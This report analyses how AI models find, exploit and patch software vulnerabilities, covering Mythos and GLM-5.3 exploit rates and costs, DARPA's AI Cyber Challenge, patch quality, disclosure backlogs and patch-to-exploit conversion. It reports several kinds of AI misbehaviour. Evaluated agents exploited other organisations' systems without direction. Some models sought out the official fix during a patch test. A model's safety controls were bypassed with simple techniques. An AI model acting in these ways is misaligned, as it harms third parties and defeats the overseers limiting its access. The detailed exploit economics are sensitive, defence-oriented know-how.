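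Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) partly supports Schneier on the comparison with other models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, thinks earlier models were already very good at finding bugs, and that the surge under Glasswing may owe a lot to the free use Anthropic offered, worth up to $100 million. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

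Whether the extra bugs come from a better model or a bigger budget makes little difference to the supply of exploits, but it does affect who can get them. If older models find most of the same flaws, anyone who can pay for the computing can still find many of them, even with access to Mythos restricted.

The published costs of finding bugs with AI are low. Carlini and colleagues spent under $20,000 to run their agents a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs produced several dozen findings in addition to a 27-year-old flaw that lets a remote attacker crash the machine. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000.

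### How much of the work needs people

The number of skilled people BUSBY employed limited its output. To see whether that limit still holds, Lbath and colleagues rate what AI systems have done on real software, using a scale modelled on the levels of automation for cars. At A0 the system contributes nothing, and at A1 it only advises. At A2 it carries out steps that a person specifies. At A3 it plans and runs the whole task, but a person still prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck. At A4 it completes the task on a given target without human help, and at A5 it also picks its own targets and works across many of them for long periods.

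The survey counts a level only if most of the results the system delivers are correct, a standard it calls "capable". "Expert" means that results are correct as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten where no expert rate exists. Both terms describe the share of reported bugs that are real. Nobody knows how many bugs the systems miss.

In early 2024 models worked at A2. XBOW reached A4 at the capable standard in June 2025, and an agent for Android apps reached A4 at the expert standard that August. In May 2026 Mythos met the expert standard on code that specialists and fuzzers had examined for years. The survey used AI agents to read and score thousands of sources, and two of its authors reviewed every step in the final timeline. Excluding claims that rest only on a developer's word moves the date for A4 from June to August 2025.

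The survey's main example of A5 is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems over days to weeks, without human direction. Hugging Face, one of the organisations they attacked, and the evaluation group METR both confirmed this. Similar events involving models from other labs, including Anthropic and Meta, have since come to light.

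At A4, how much an arsenal's owner can search depends mainly on how much computing it can afford. Expertise also matters less at the start of the process. Engineers at Anthropic with no security training asked Mythos in the evening to find a way to take over a remote machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

An intelligence agency or a gang may not want to run such searches on an American company's servers, where the company can see them or refuse them. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download them and run them in private. Lbath and colleagues measured how many months passed between the first system to reach A4 and the first public and open-weight systems to do so:

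| Task and standard | Public system | Open-weight system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs, capable | 5.0 months | 9.9 months |
| Confirming bugs, capable | 2.3 months | 9.9 months |
| Finding bugs, expert | 8.9 months | 13.7 months |
| Confirming bugs, expert | 8.9 months | 13.7 months |

Some of these delays rest on very few sources. Without the earliest source at either end, the public delay at the expert standard could range from a few days to almost ten months. In the survey, all the delays are upper limits, because they are measured to the first documented use on real software, and someone may have done the same thing earlier without publishing it. Open-weight models match closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks after about eight months, while other evaluators estimate a gap of four to seven months.

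The most recent releases fit the lower end of that range. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June 2026, had similar cyber abilities to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Its successor, GLM-5.3, which CAISI rated the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, came out in August, four months after Mythos reached its first partners. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. This seems to have achieved little, since Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, got round the controls with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*.

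### Why most findings never reach an arsenal

A vulnerability is worth stocking only if it gives an attacker something useful, such as control of the machine. The exploit for it also has to work reliably on software that the attacker's targets run, and it often has to work in a chain with other exploits. Anthropic's OpenBSD bug doesn't give a spy anything useful, because crashing a server doesn't let anyone read its files.

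In Anthropic's work on Firefox with Opus 4.6, few of the bugs the model found led to working exploits. The model produced 112 reports, and Carlini and colleagues say that every one was a real bug. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, point out that only 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of them of high severity. The model then tried several hundred times to write exploits for the bugs it had found, at a cost of about $4,000. Two attempts succeeded, both in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. Firefox's other defences would have stopped both exploits in real use.

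Mythos did far better in the same experiment, with 181 working exploits and 29 near misses. The 181 are successful attempts, many of them presumably on the same flaws, so an arsenal would have gained a few dozen distinct exploits at most. These would all have been n-day exploits, because Mozilla had already patched the flaws.

Anthropic also tested its models on a wider range of software, running each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and grading the worst crash from each run. Mythos caused 595 crashes in the two mildest grades and a handful in the next two. It took full control of ten fully patched targets, fewer than 2% of the cases where it caused a crash. Opus 4.6 caused about 275 crashes and never gained control.

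Fasano and colleagues compared Mythos with GLM-5.3 on a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, counting only complete exploits. Lbath and colleagues report that in this comparison GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos in 14%, a difference too small to show which model is better.

At a 12% success rate per attempt, the number of exploits a holder would get depends on how much repeated attempts help. If every flaw were equally hard and every attempt independent, ten attempts on one flaw would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.88^10) of succeeding at least once. At the other extreme, the model might always succeed on 12% of flaws and never on the rest, so repeated attempts would add nothing. A holder with 100 such flaws who made ten attempts on each could therefore expect between 12 and 72 exploits. Many flaws can't be exploited at all. ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities,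 and its designers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of these would let an attacker run code, even with the standard protections switched off.

These rates give a very rough estimate of how many exploits an arsenal could gain from the 1,094 serious vulnerabilities that the outside firms confirmed. At just under 2%, it would gain about 20, somewhat more than BUSBY added in a year, and at 12% it would gain about 130. Nobody has measured either rate on these vulnerabilities, so the true figure could lie outside this range. But Anthropic's scan took only a few months, and the confirmed vulnerabilities came from less than a third of the findings that the model had rated serious. A malicious organisation with a similar budget could plausibly add several times as many exploits a year as BUSBY did, and perhaps far more.

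The time needed to write each exploit has also fallen. BUSBY's median was 22 days. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos took hours to write exploits that professional testers thought would have taken them weeks. In one case, it scanned for several hours, found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of the server. It had no human help after the first request.

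Models can also build exploit chains, which combine several vulnerabilities and are harder to write. Mythos produced nearly a dozen for the Linux kernel, each combining two to four vulnerabilities. These give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. The model also found many Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. It wrote exploits for flaws in every major web browser. Anthropic's researchers worked with the model to join the pieces of the most ambitious chain, which led from a web page to the core of the operating system.

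Epoch AI considers exploit writing the real advance. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this skill, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos far outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a test built around the engine inside Chrome, but at a very high cost.

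Many of the best targets for an arsenal are closed-source, and BUSBY's exploits targeted Microsoft more often than any other vendor. AI can search such software without the original source code. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos reconstruct plausible source code from finished programs, look for flaws in it, and check its ideas against the original programs. They report exploits for closed-source desktop operating systems, and flaws in phone firmware that let them take over the device.

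The success rates above don't measure reliability in real operations, which is the big gap in the evidence. Benchmarks count an exploit as a success if it works on a test machine whose exact configuration the model can examine. An agency needs an exploit to work on someone else's machine, which may run a slightly different version, without causing a crash that leads somebody to check the logs. The rates therefore probably overstate how often a model produces an exploit that an agency would use.

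### What gets cheap and what stays expensive

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of producing, proving and fixing bugs. They mainly argue that people use "bug" for several products with different costs and buyers: a suspicion that a flaw exists, a confirmed vulnerability, a demonstration that it does harm, a tested fix, and a working exploit chain. AI has made suspicions very cheap to produce, but that doesn't necessarily lower the price of an exploit chain.

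To show where the money goes, they split the cost of a search into parts. Let *G* be the cost of generating *N* candidate reports and *V* the cost of checking them, and let *s* be the share that turn out to be vulnerabilities. Each confirmed vulnerability then costs

(*G* + *V*) / (*N* × *s*).

If *I* is the cost of working out which vulnerabilities are exploitable, and *e* is the share that are, each exploitable one costs

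(*G* + *V* + *I*) / (*N* × *s* × *e*).

In the Firefox case, *N* was 112 and *s* was 22/112, or about 20%. Anthropic didn't publish the other costs, so Pesoli and colleagues try plausible values. They assume that generating the reports cost $5,000 to $20,000 and that an expert took half an hour to two hours to check each one, which puts the total cost of checking at $5,600 to $56,000. On these assumptions, each confirmed vulnerability cost about $480 to $3,450, and checking could easily have cost more than running the model. With the $4,000 for exploit attempts added, each of the two crude exploits cost $7,300 to $40,000.

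Those sums are far less than what buyers offer for a finished product. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome. Pesoli and colleagues explain that buyers pay such prices for exclusive access that works reliably and quietly on current versions, which the two Firefox exploits were very far from providing. They expect the market to split, with raw reports losing value while production-grade exploit chains stay expensive.

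The distinction between products is sound and useful. The forecast about chains is less well supported, because the paper's only figure for the cost of an exploit comes from Opus 4.6. Mythos succeeded 181 times where Opus had succeeded twice. Even if each attempt with Mythos cost ten times as much, a success would have cost about $220 instead of $2,000. These were crude exploits in a test environment, but the step described as expensive in the paper had already become much cheaper for anyone with access to Mythos.

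The paper is also about defenders, and attackers can skip some of their work. A defender has to prepare a fix, have a maintainer review it, and ship it, and Pesoli and colleagues expect those steps to become the bottleneck. Someone building an arsenal does none of this and can stop checking reports after finding the few exploits they need. They do have to make the exploits reliable and stealthy and learn about the target, but there are no public figures on how much AI has reduced that work.

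Cheap exploits might also change attackers' behaviour less than their price suggests. Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers take the cheapest path that works, often a stolen password. In the breaches that Verizon studied for its 2025 report, intruders got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases and by abusing credentials in 22%. Mandiant, which investigates a different set of incidents, found that exploitation was the most common way in, at 33%. Many of the exploited vulnerabilities were already public. An attacker who can use an old flaw or a password has little reason to spend even $220 on a new exploit, though one facing a well-defended target has more reason to.

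### Are attackers already doing this?

In May 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had used AI to build a zero-day exploit, and that state-backed groups were also using models in their operations. This is the most direct public evidence that AI has added to an attacker's stock, and it shows that attackers can do in practice what Anthropic's researchers did in a laboratory. But it is very weak evidence of how fast AI adds exploits. Google's group had counted 90 zero-days that attackers used during 2025, so one known case is a small addition.

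Attackers have used agents in other incidents, but these don't show that the agents found new flaws. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had disrupted an espionage campaign its own model had largely carried out. In September 2026 the security company Gambit described agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers at a cost of $25 each. An agent can do a lot of damage with known vulnerabilities and stolen passwords, but a break-in adds to a stock of exploits only if the agent discovers something new.

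Lbath and colleagues accept that attackers have used AI agents but know of no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to such agents. This could mean that few attackers have used AI to replenish their arsenals, but it could equally reflect the limits of what investigators can see. An exploit rarely carries any sign of what wrote it, and one kept in reserve doesn't appear anywhere. Pesoli and colleagues also note that the holders of the best exploits tend to use them against targets that never appear in public incident reports.

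## Can AI repair bugs as fast as it finds them?

The AI systems that find bugs for an attacker can also write plausible fixes for the software's maker in minutes. Confirming that a fix is correct and getting the attention of whoever controls the code are much harder, and these two steps now limit how fast repair can deplete an arsenal.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatic repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised it with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. ARPA-H committed $20 million, according to its *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds, proves and repairs vulnerabilities without human help. In an earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, such systems attacked and defended programs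 written for the contest. This time they worked on real open-source software in C and Java, including curl and the network tool Wireshark, and could use commercial language models.

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the contest from the finalists' code, the organisers' records and conversations with the teams. People from the winning team and from Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, helped write it, so it is well informed but not neutral.

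Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, during which the teams could not intervene. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems had to search a whole program in 16 of the 48 scored tasks, and a recent change to a program in the other 32. The organisers planted 63 bugs, most of which they wrote themselves and modelled on old, public vulnerabilities. They planted none in eight of the tasks, to test whether the systems would find real bugs.

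The scoring favoured repair. A patch earned up to 6 points, an input that proved a bug by making the program fail earned up to 2, and judging whether another tool's alert was genuine earned up to 1. A system could earn up to 7 more by correctly linking the input, patch and alert for the same bug, but a wrong link subtracted those points instead.

Speed counted too. Except for the links, the organisers multiplied the points for each submission by

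0.5 + (time left) / (2 × time allowed),

so an immediate patch was worth 6 points and a last-minute one 3. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole program and six to search a change. A patch that arrived 45 minutes into a six-hour task was worth about 5.6 points.

The organisers then multiplied the total for each task by 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%.

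To count as a repair, a patch had to compile and prevent a crash on every crashing input that any team or the organisers had for that bug. No system could run a test this strict by itself, because it had only its own inputs.

### From a crash to a patch

Buttercup, the second-place system from the New York security company Trail of Bits, combined a fuzzer with a language model. When a task arrived, Buttercup built the program and started fuzzing it. Fuzzers get stuck when a program accepts only carefully structured input, such as a PDF with a form inside it, so Buttercup had the language model read the code and write small scripts that generated suitable inputs. The fuzzer then varied those inputs.

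When an input exposed a memory error, a checking tool built into the program stopped the program and reported where the error occurred. Buttercup passed this report to a group of patching agents. One worked out the cause, one fetched the relevant code and one wrote a patch. Buttercup then rebuilt the program, reran several of the crashing inputs and ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, another agent studied the failure and the group tried again. Finally, Buttercup looked for the smallest set of patches that stopped all known crashes, because the organisers counted surplus patches as mistakes.

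Trail of Bits used language models only for jobs that older tools did badly, and chose mid-priced ones. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, had eight patching agents of different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a patch that passed. Two other finalists also fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes to see whether it still failed.

### What the systems found and fixed

The finalists together found 54 planted bugs and patched 43 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, compared with two hours in the 2024 semifinal.

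Two sets of percentages have been published for these results. At the award ceremony, the figures were 77% of planted bugs found and 61% patched, based on the total of 70 that Andrew Carney, who ran the programme for DARPA, gave in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. The organisers later established that there were only 63 planted bugs. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) explains the correction, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%. The 68% is a share of all the planted bugs, although DARPA's article still describes it as a share of the bugs the systems identified. The systems patched 80% of the 54 bugs they identified.

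The systems also found real bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these in August 2025, of which the systems had patched 11, all in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real bugs in ten projects, of which the systems had patched 12. That repair rate of 48% is well below the 80% for planted bugs. This is a small sample of real bugs, but the planted ones may well have been easier to repair.

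DARPA's best-known cost figure, about $152 per successful task, also counts a crashing input or a correct verdict on an alert as a success, so it is not the price of a repair. Trail of Bits (2025) reports spending $39,600 to find 28 vulnerabilities and patch 19. That comes to about $2,100 per patched bug, including the cost of finding bugs.

### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta outscored Trail of Bits by 392.8 points to 219.4, mainly because its system, Atlantis, kept running. Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, stopped after the third of seven phases, and the system from third-placed Theori stopped after the fourth. Another system produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single bug before it ran out of resources. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for proving bugs but only 14.2 for patches, because the code that submitted its patches had a fault. Theori had more raw points than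 Trail of Bits but lost 16.3 for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 behind.

To measure how hard the bugs were, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on them after the contest. An ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running a model from February 2025, correctly patched 33 when the researchers gave it the crashing inputs. The finalists found 22 bugs that the fuzzer missed, a result the researchers credit largely to language models. But a system that applied only the basic techniques, but did so reliably, would have placed in the top three.

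The planted bugs were also easier to find and fix than those in a real search. The organisers supplied a fuzzing entry point for every scored program. In the tasks about recent changes, a planted bug was somewhere in 163 to 1,407 changed lines, and some bugs were backdoors marked with the word "flag" that a system only had to delete. The organisers can calculate a success rate for planted bugs because they know how many there are, but nobody knows how many real bugs the systems missed. The contest also had no maintainers, who in real projects can reject a patch or leave it unread.

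DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software and work with its maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time this follow-up ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. This is good evidence that the systems work outside the contest, but weaker evidence about repair, because there is no matching count of fixes. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them.

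### Repair in production

By October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 fixes from Google's CodeMender, an agent for repairing security flaws, according to Lbath and colleagues. CodeMender checks whether each patch removes the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else, and forwards only those that pass. Around the same time, Linux maintainers merged fixes from PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing patches to older versions of the kernel.

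In their survey, Lbath and colleagues use these cases to mark when AI could write patches without human help and get most of them right. Agents had reached the same level in finding bugs only four months earlier. They became as reliable as experts at finding bugs in August 2025 and at patching in September 2026. Lbath and colleagues warn that this 13-month gap probably reflects how rarely anyone reports whether patches are correct.

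The evidence for September 2026 comes from the Defense Factory, OpenAI's system for continuously finding and fixing flaws in its own services. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how the system grew out of an emergency effort by more than 250 employees. Agents search the code, merge duplicate findings (37% of the total) and try to reproduce the rest on running copies of the services. They reproduced 19.5% of findings, and after this step 0.81% of reports were false alarms. Other agents assign each flaw to a team, write a patch and test it, and people review the consequential changes.

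OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes, or about one in 190. This rate is impressively low for patches that AI wrote in full, and it suggests that the patches rarely disrupted the services. It is weaker evidence that they closed the holes, because engineers roll back a change when something visibly goes wrong, and a patch that leaves an attacker a way in causes no outage. OpenAI retests some fixes after deployment, but it has published neither the results nor the number of fixes behind the percentage. Lbath and colleagues treat the rollback rate as a sign of expert correctness, which seems generous.

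### Why a patch can pass its tests and still be wrong

The usual way to check a patch is to run the crashing input again to confirm that the program no longer crashes, then look for unwanted side effects, as Meta (2025) describes in presenting AutoPatchBench, its test for AI repair. Both checks can miss a bad patch.

In the example of Tarn's file-transfer program, the server doesn't check the length that a sender gives for a file name. Suppose it reserves 256 bytes for the name and the crashing input gives a length of 5,000. A model could add a line that rejects any length over 4,096. That would block the crashing input, and Tarn's own tests would pass because they use ordinary names, but an attacker could still get in by sending 300 bytes. Rejecting any length over 50 would close the hole but also turn away customers with long file names. The right fix compares the length with the space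 available, in every place where the program reads a file name.

Zhang and colleagues found that mistakes like these were common in Claude Code's patches. For 53 of the 63 planted bugs (84%), the agent wrote at least one patch that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. Two reviewers read the patches and found a correct one for only 33 of the 63 (52%). For a second agent, built for security work, the count fell from 57 to 31. Running the two agents cost $341 in model fees, while checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks.

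The reviewers found that some patches suppressed the crash where it appeared but left the cause elsewhere in the code. Others repaired one path to the bug and missed a second. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. Another patch removed a line that released memory, so the program slowly leaked memory.

The contest's best systems did better than these two agents. By the study's measure, 83.8% of Team Atlanta's patches and 79.2% of Trail of Bits' were accurate. Testing against several crashing inputs, fuzzing the patched program and having a model criticise the patch all seem to have helped. But the contest did not score patches by the fuller standard a human reviewer would apply, so some of the 43 repairs may have been incomplete.

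1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a much harsher test of newer models. Researchers at the password-manager company chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim, that needed changes in several places. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 write 6,480 patches, varying the tools and the instructions, and excluded 400 attempts in which a model had gone looking for the official fix. The remaining 6,080 came out as follows:

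| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of patches to be clean fixes. The actual share was only 31% with carefully checked instructions, and 15% with instructions that were deliberately wrong about the cause or the remedy. More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were fragile. For a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, the models often filtered certain characters out of the user's input, when the proper repair was to replace the unsafe component that processed it. A different malicious input might still get through.

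By contrast, GPT-5.5 and a later OpenAI model fixed between 81% and 84% of the real vulnerabilities in a benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite. Much of the gap is probably due to the difficulty of 1Password's six cases, the misleading instructions and a stricter definition of success. 1Password also acknowledges feedback that its setup may have held the models back. So 26% is too low as a general rate for current models, but it is a reason for caution about bugs whose repair spans several parts of a program. Those may include many that people have overlooked for years.

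Human programmers also make such mistakes. Lbath and colleagues cite a study by Li and Paxson in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely. AI patches look worse in most comparisons, though many of those comparisons use old models. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) found that Llama 3.3 introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as human developers did when fixing the same kinds of software issue. That model dates from 2024 and worked without the tools that agents use to test their code.

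Some of these errors matter more than others to anyone holding an exploit. A patch that blocks the attack but garbles a picture still disables the exploit, at least until someone withdraws the patch. If a patch blocks only one malicious input, the holder may be able to get around it in an afternoon. In 1Password's results, about 46% of patches fixed the original vulnerability without adding a new one, and roughly 30% did so without being fragile.

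Each attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, so at the average success rate, generating a clean fix cost about $8 to $11. Each clean fix comes with about three bad patches, and the maintainer has to work out which one to keep. Anthropic told 1Password that writing patches had outpaced verifying them. It recommended testing patches by running the code and having experts make the final decision.

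### Where repairs stall

Someone with authority over the code still has to accept a correct patch. Lbath and colleagues compared how many reported bugs were fixed in different programmes. The table gives some of their figures, including those for OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, two fuzzing services that predate AI bug hunting.

| Programme | How reports reach the code's owner | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
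| OSS-Fuzz, to 2021 | Built into the owner's own work | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Big Sleep, October 2026 | A few selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | A few selected reports | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, 2019–23 | In bulk | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Anthropic, checked by outside firms, November 2026 | In bulk | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, November 2026 | In bulk | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
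| Anthropic, sent directly, November 2026 | In bulk | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Anthropic's programme shows how quickly a backlog can build up. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays the company's figures for 22 May. By that date, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Reports grew between six and seven times as fast as patches over those five months. At that rate of patching, and with no new reports, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the rest.

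Many of the bugs AI finds don't reach a maintainer. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate bugs. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real, but fewer than 1,900 had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the others are duplicates. Anthropic says that it and its partners have also confirmed many bugs that they lack the capacity to report, and that human review limits the programme's pace.

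Patch the Planet is meant to spare maintainers some of this work. OpenAI founded it with Trail of Bits, whose engineers use AI to look for bugs in open-source projects such as Python, Go and curl, and then help to fix them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 merged patches by the announcement in June. In August, Trail of Bits listed 2,055 reported issues and 679 written patches. Maintainers had accepted 472 of those patches, or 70%, and 207 were still open. Although the programme was designed to provide patches as well as reports, its engineers had reported about three issues for every patch they wrote.

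### Why owners fix more of what they find

Companies that scan their own code avoid much of this delay. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Lbath and colleagues say that three vendors have shipped security fixes for their own products at many times their earlier rate.

A company fixing its own software can test a suspected bug on its own build, knows which parts of the program an attacker can reach, and can decide how many findings to take on each week. It can also assign the work to a paid employee and put the patch in the next release without asking anyone. The maintainer of a small open-source library may be a volunteer who gets an email from a stranger describing thirty bugs and has to work out which are real. OpenAI had to set up some of the arrangements for handling findings in its own software. It says many findings had been waiting for someone to take responsibility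 for them, and that teams now accept 90.6% of the flaws the Defense Factory assigns to them.

The difference between OSS-Fuzz and syzbot supports this explanation, because both rely on fuzzing and neither owes its results to AI. Projects that had built OSS-Fuzz into their work fixed 71% of the bugs it found within 90 days, while Linux kernel developers fixed 26% of the bugs syzbot reported to them in the same time. Sending bug reports in bulk to people who had not planned for them worked badly before language models, and AI has greatly increased the number of such reports.

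The shares in the table still can't be used to rank the programmes, because they count different things over different periods. Google has been sending Big Sleep's few reports for about two years, while many of Anthropic's are recent, so maintainers have had less time to fix them. If every fix took exactly 90 days, a programme that had sent half its reports in the past month could have at most 50% fixed. Patch the Planet's total covers potential bugs and, according to Trail of Bits, includes reports that maintainers or engineers closed during checking. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures include only fixes made within 90 days, while the others include all fixes up to the date of the count.

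Duplicates and earlier fixes make the figures even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many findings had turned out to be duplicates. The dashboard counts a bug as patched only if the patch came after the report. Yet VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found several entries where the patch seemed to predate the report, perhaps because someone else had already found the same bug.

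Anthropic's direct reports also skip the outside check, so some are false alarms, but these can't explain much of the gap. If only half of the 3,216 reports were real, maintainers would still have fixed only about 10% of the real bugs. To match the 25% fixed among checked reports, only 660 could be real, or about one in five, whereas the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. The reports' age, their severity and the maintainers' workload probably matter more, but the published totals don't separate their effects.

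For now, the backlog protects whoever holds an exploit for one of these bugs.

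## Does a patch take an exploit out of the arsenal?

When a maintainer releases a patch for one of these bugs, anyone who holds an exploit for it starts to lose targets. But everyone else can now read the patch and work out where the flaw was. Tarn's June 2022 fix added a check on the length of a file name. A criminal who compared the old program with the new one would have noticed the check and found the flaw that the agency had kept secret for two years. Both the criminal and the agency could then have used it against the hospital until the autumn of 2023 and against the warehouse server until 2026.

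In March 2017 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept an exploit for. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the makers of the WannaCry worm used it to encrypt files on more than 200,000 computers that lacked the patch. AI may let attackers build such an exploit from the patch alone, without needing a leak.

### From a patch to an exploit in hours

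Comparing a program before and after a fix is an old technique, but it used to take a specialist. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much of the work Anthropic's models could do. For each of 18 security fixes to the engine that runs web pages' code in Firefox, they gave the model the source code change, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix.

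Mythos crashed the old version through 14 of the 18 flaws, the first time after about 12 minutes. It then wrote working exploits for eight of them, the first in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model that the researchers ran without its safeguards, wrote two working exploits.

Mozilla published these fixes in its source code a median of 19 days before it shipped them. During that time the flaws were still zero-days, although anyone could read the fixes. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines is called the patch gap.

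Microsoft keeps the source code of Windows secret, so attackers have to compare the compiled programs from before and after a patch. Mythos could do this too. It built eight exploits from 21 patches, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos crashed Windows using 13 of those 14 and took full control using at least one.

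For comparison, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit, and the 59 days between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry. Neither figure measures how long it took to develop an exploit. Attackers may have had other priorities, and WannaCry's makers used an existing exploit. The speed-up is probably large, but these figures aren't enough to estimate its size.

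The Firefox test was also easier than a real attack would be. The researchers gave the model each security fix, whereas an attacker watching Mozilla's public code would have to pick it out from many ordinary changes. They also tested the engine without the rest of the browser's defences, so an attacker would probably need at least one more exploit to reach a user's files.

### An open-weight model and six Firefox releases

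*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI study that removed both of these aids. The researchers used GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, to attack the whole browser. They gave it a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that version's release, and told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026), a German trade article on the study. The model worked out for itself which changes concerned security, then chose which flaws to use and how to combine them.

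GLM-5.3 tried to build a web page that would send the attacker a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12.

Six versions in 40 days is about one a week. At $1,000 per exploit, an attacker who needed a new one for every version would spend around $55,000 a year on computing, and each exploit would work against an up-to-date browser for less than a week. That is a stock of one exploit with a turnover rate above 5,000%. An attacker could afford this, but it would be far too expensive for an agency that needs weeks of an expert's time for each exploit.

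But the $1,000 excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. It spent about the same amount on Chrome without success. Ament and colleagues think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might change that result.

Public fixes alone were also not always enough to build an attack. Against the most recent versions, the attacks combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make further attacks of this kind harder.

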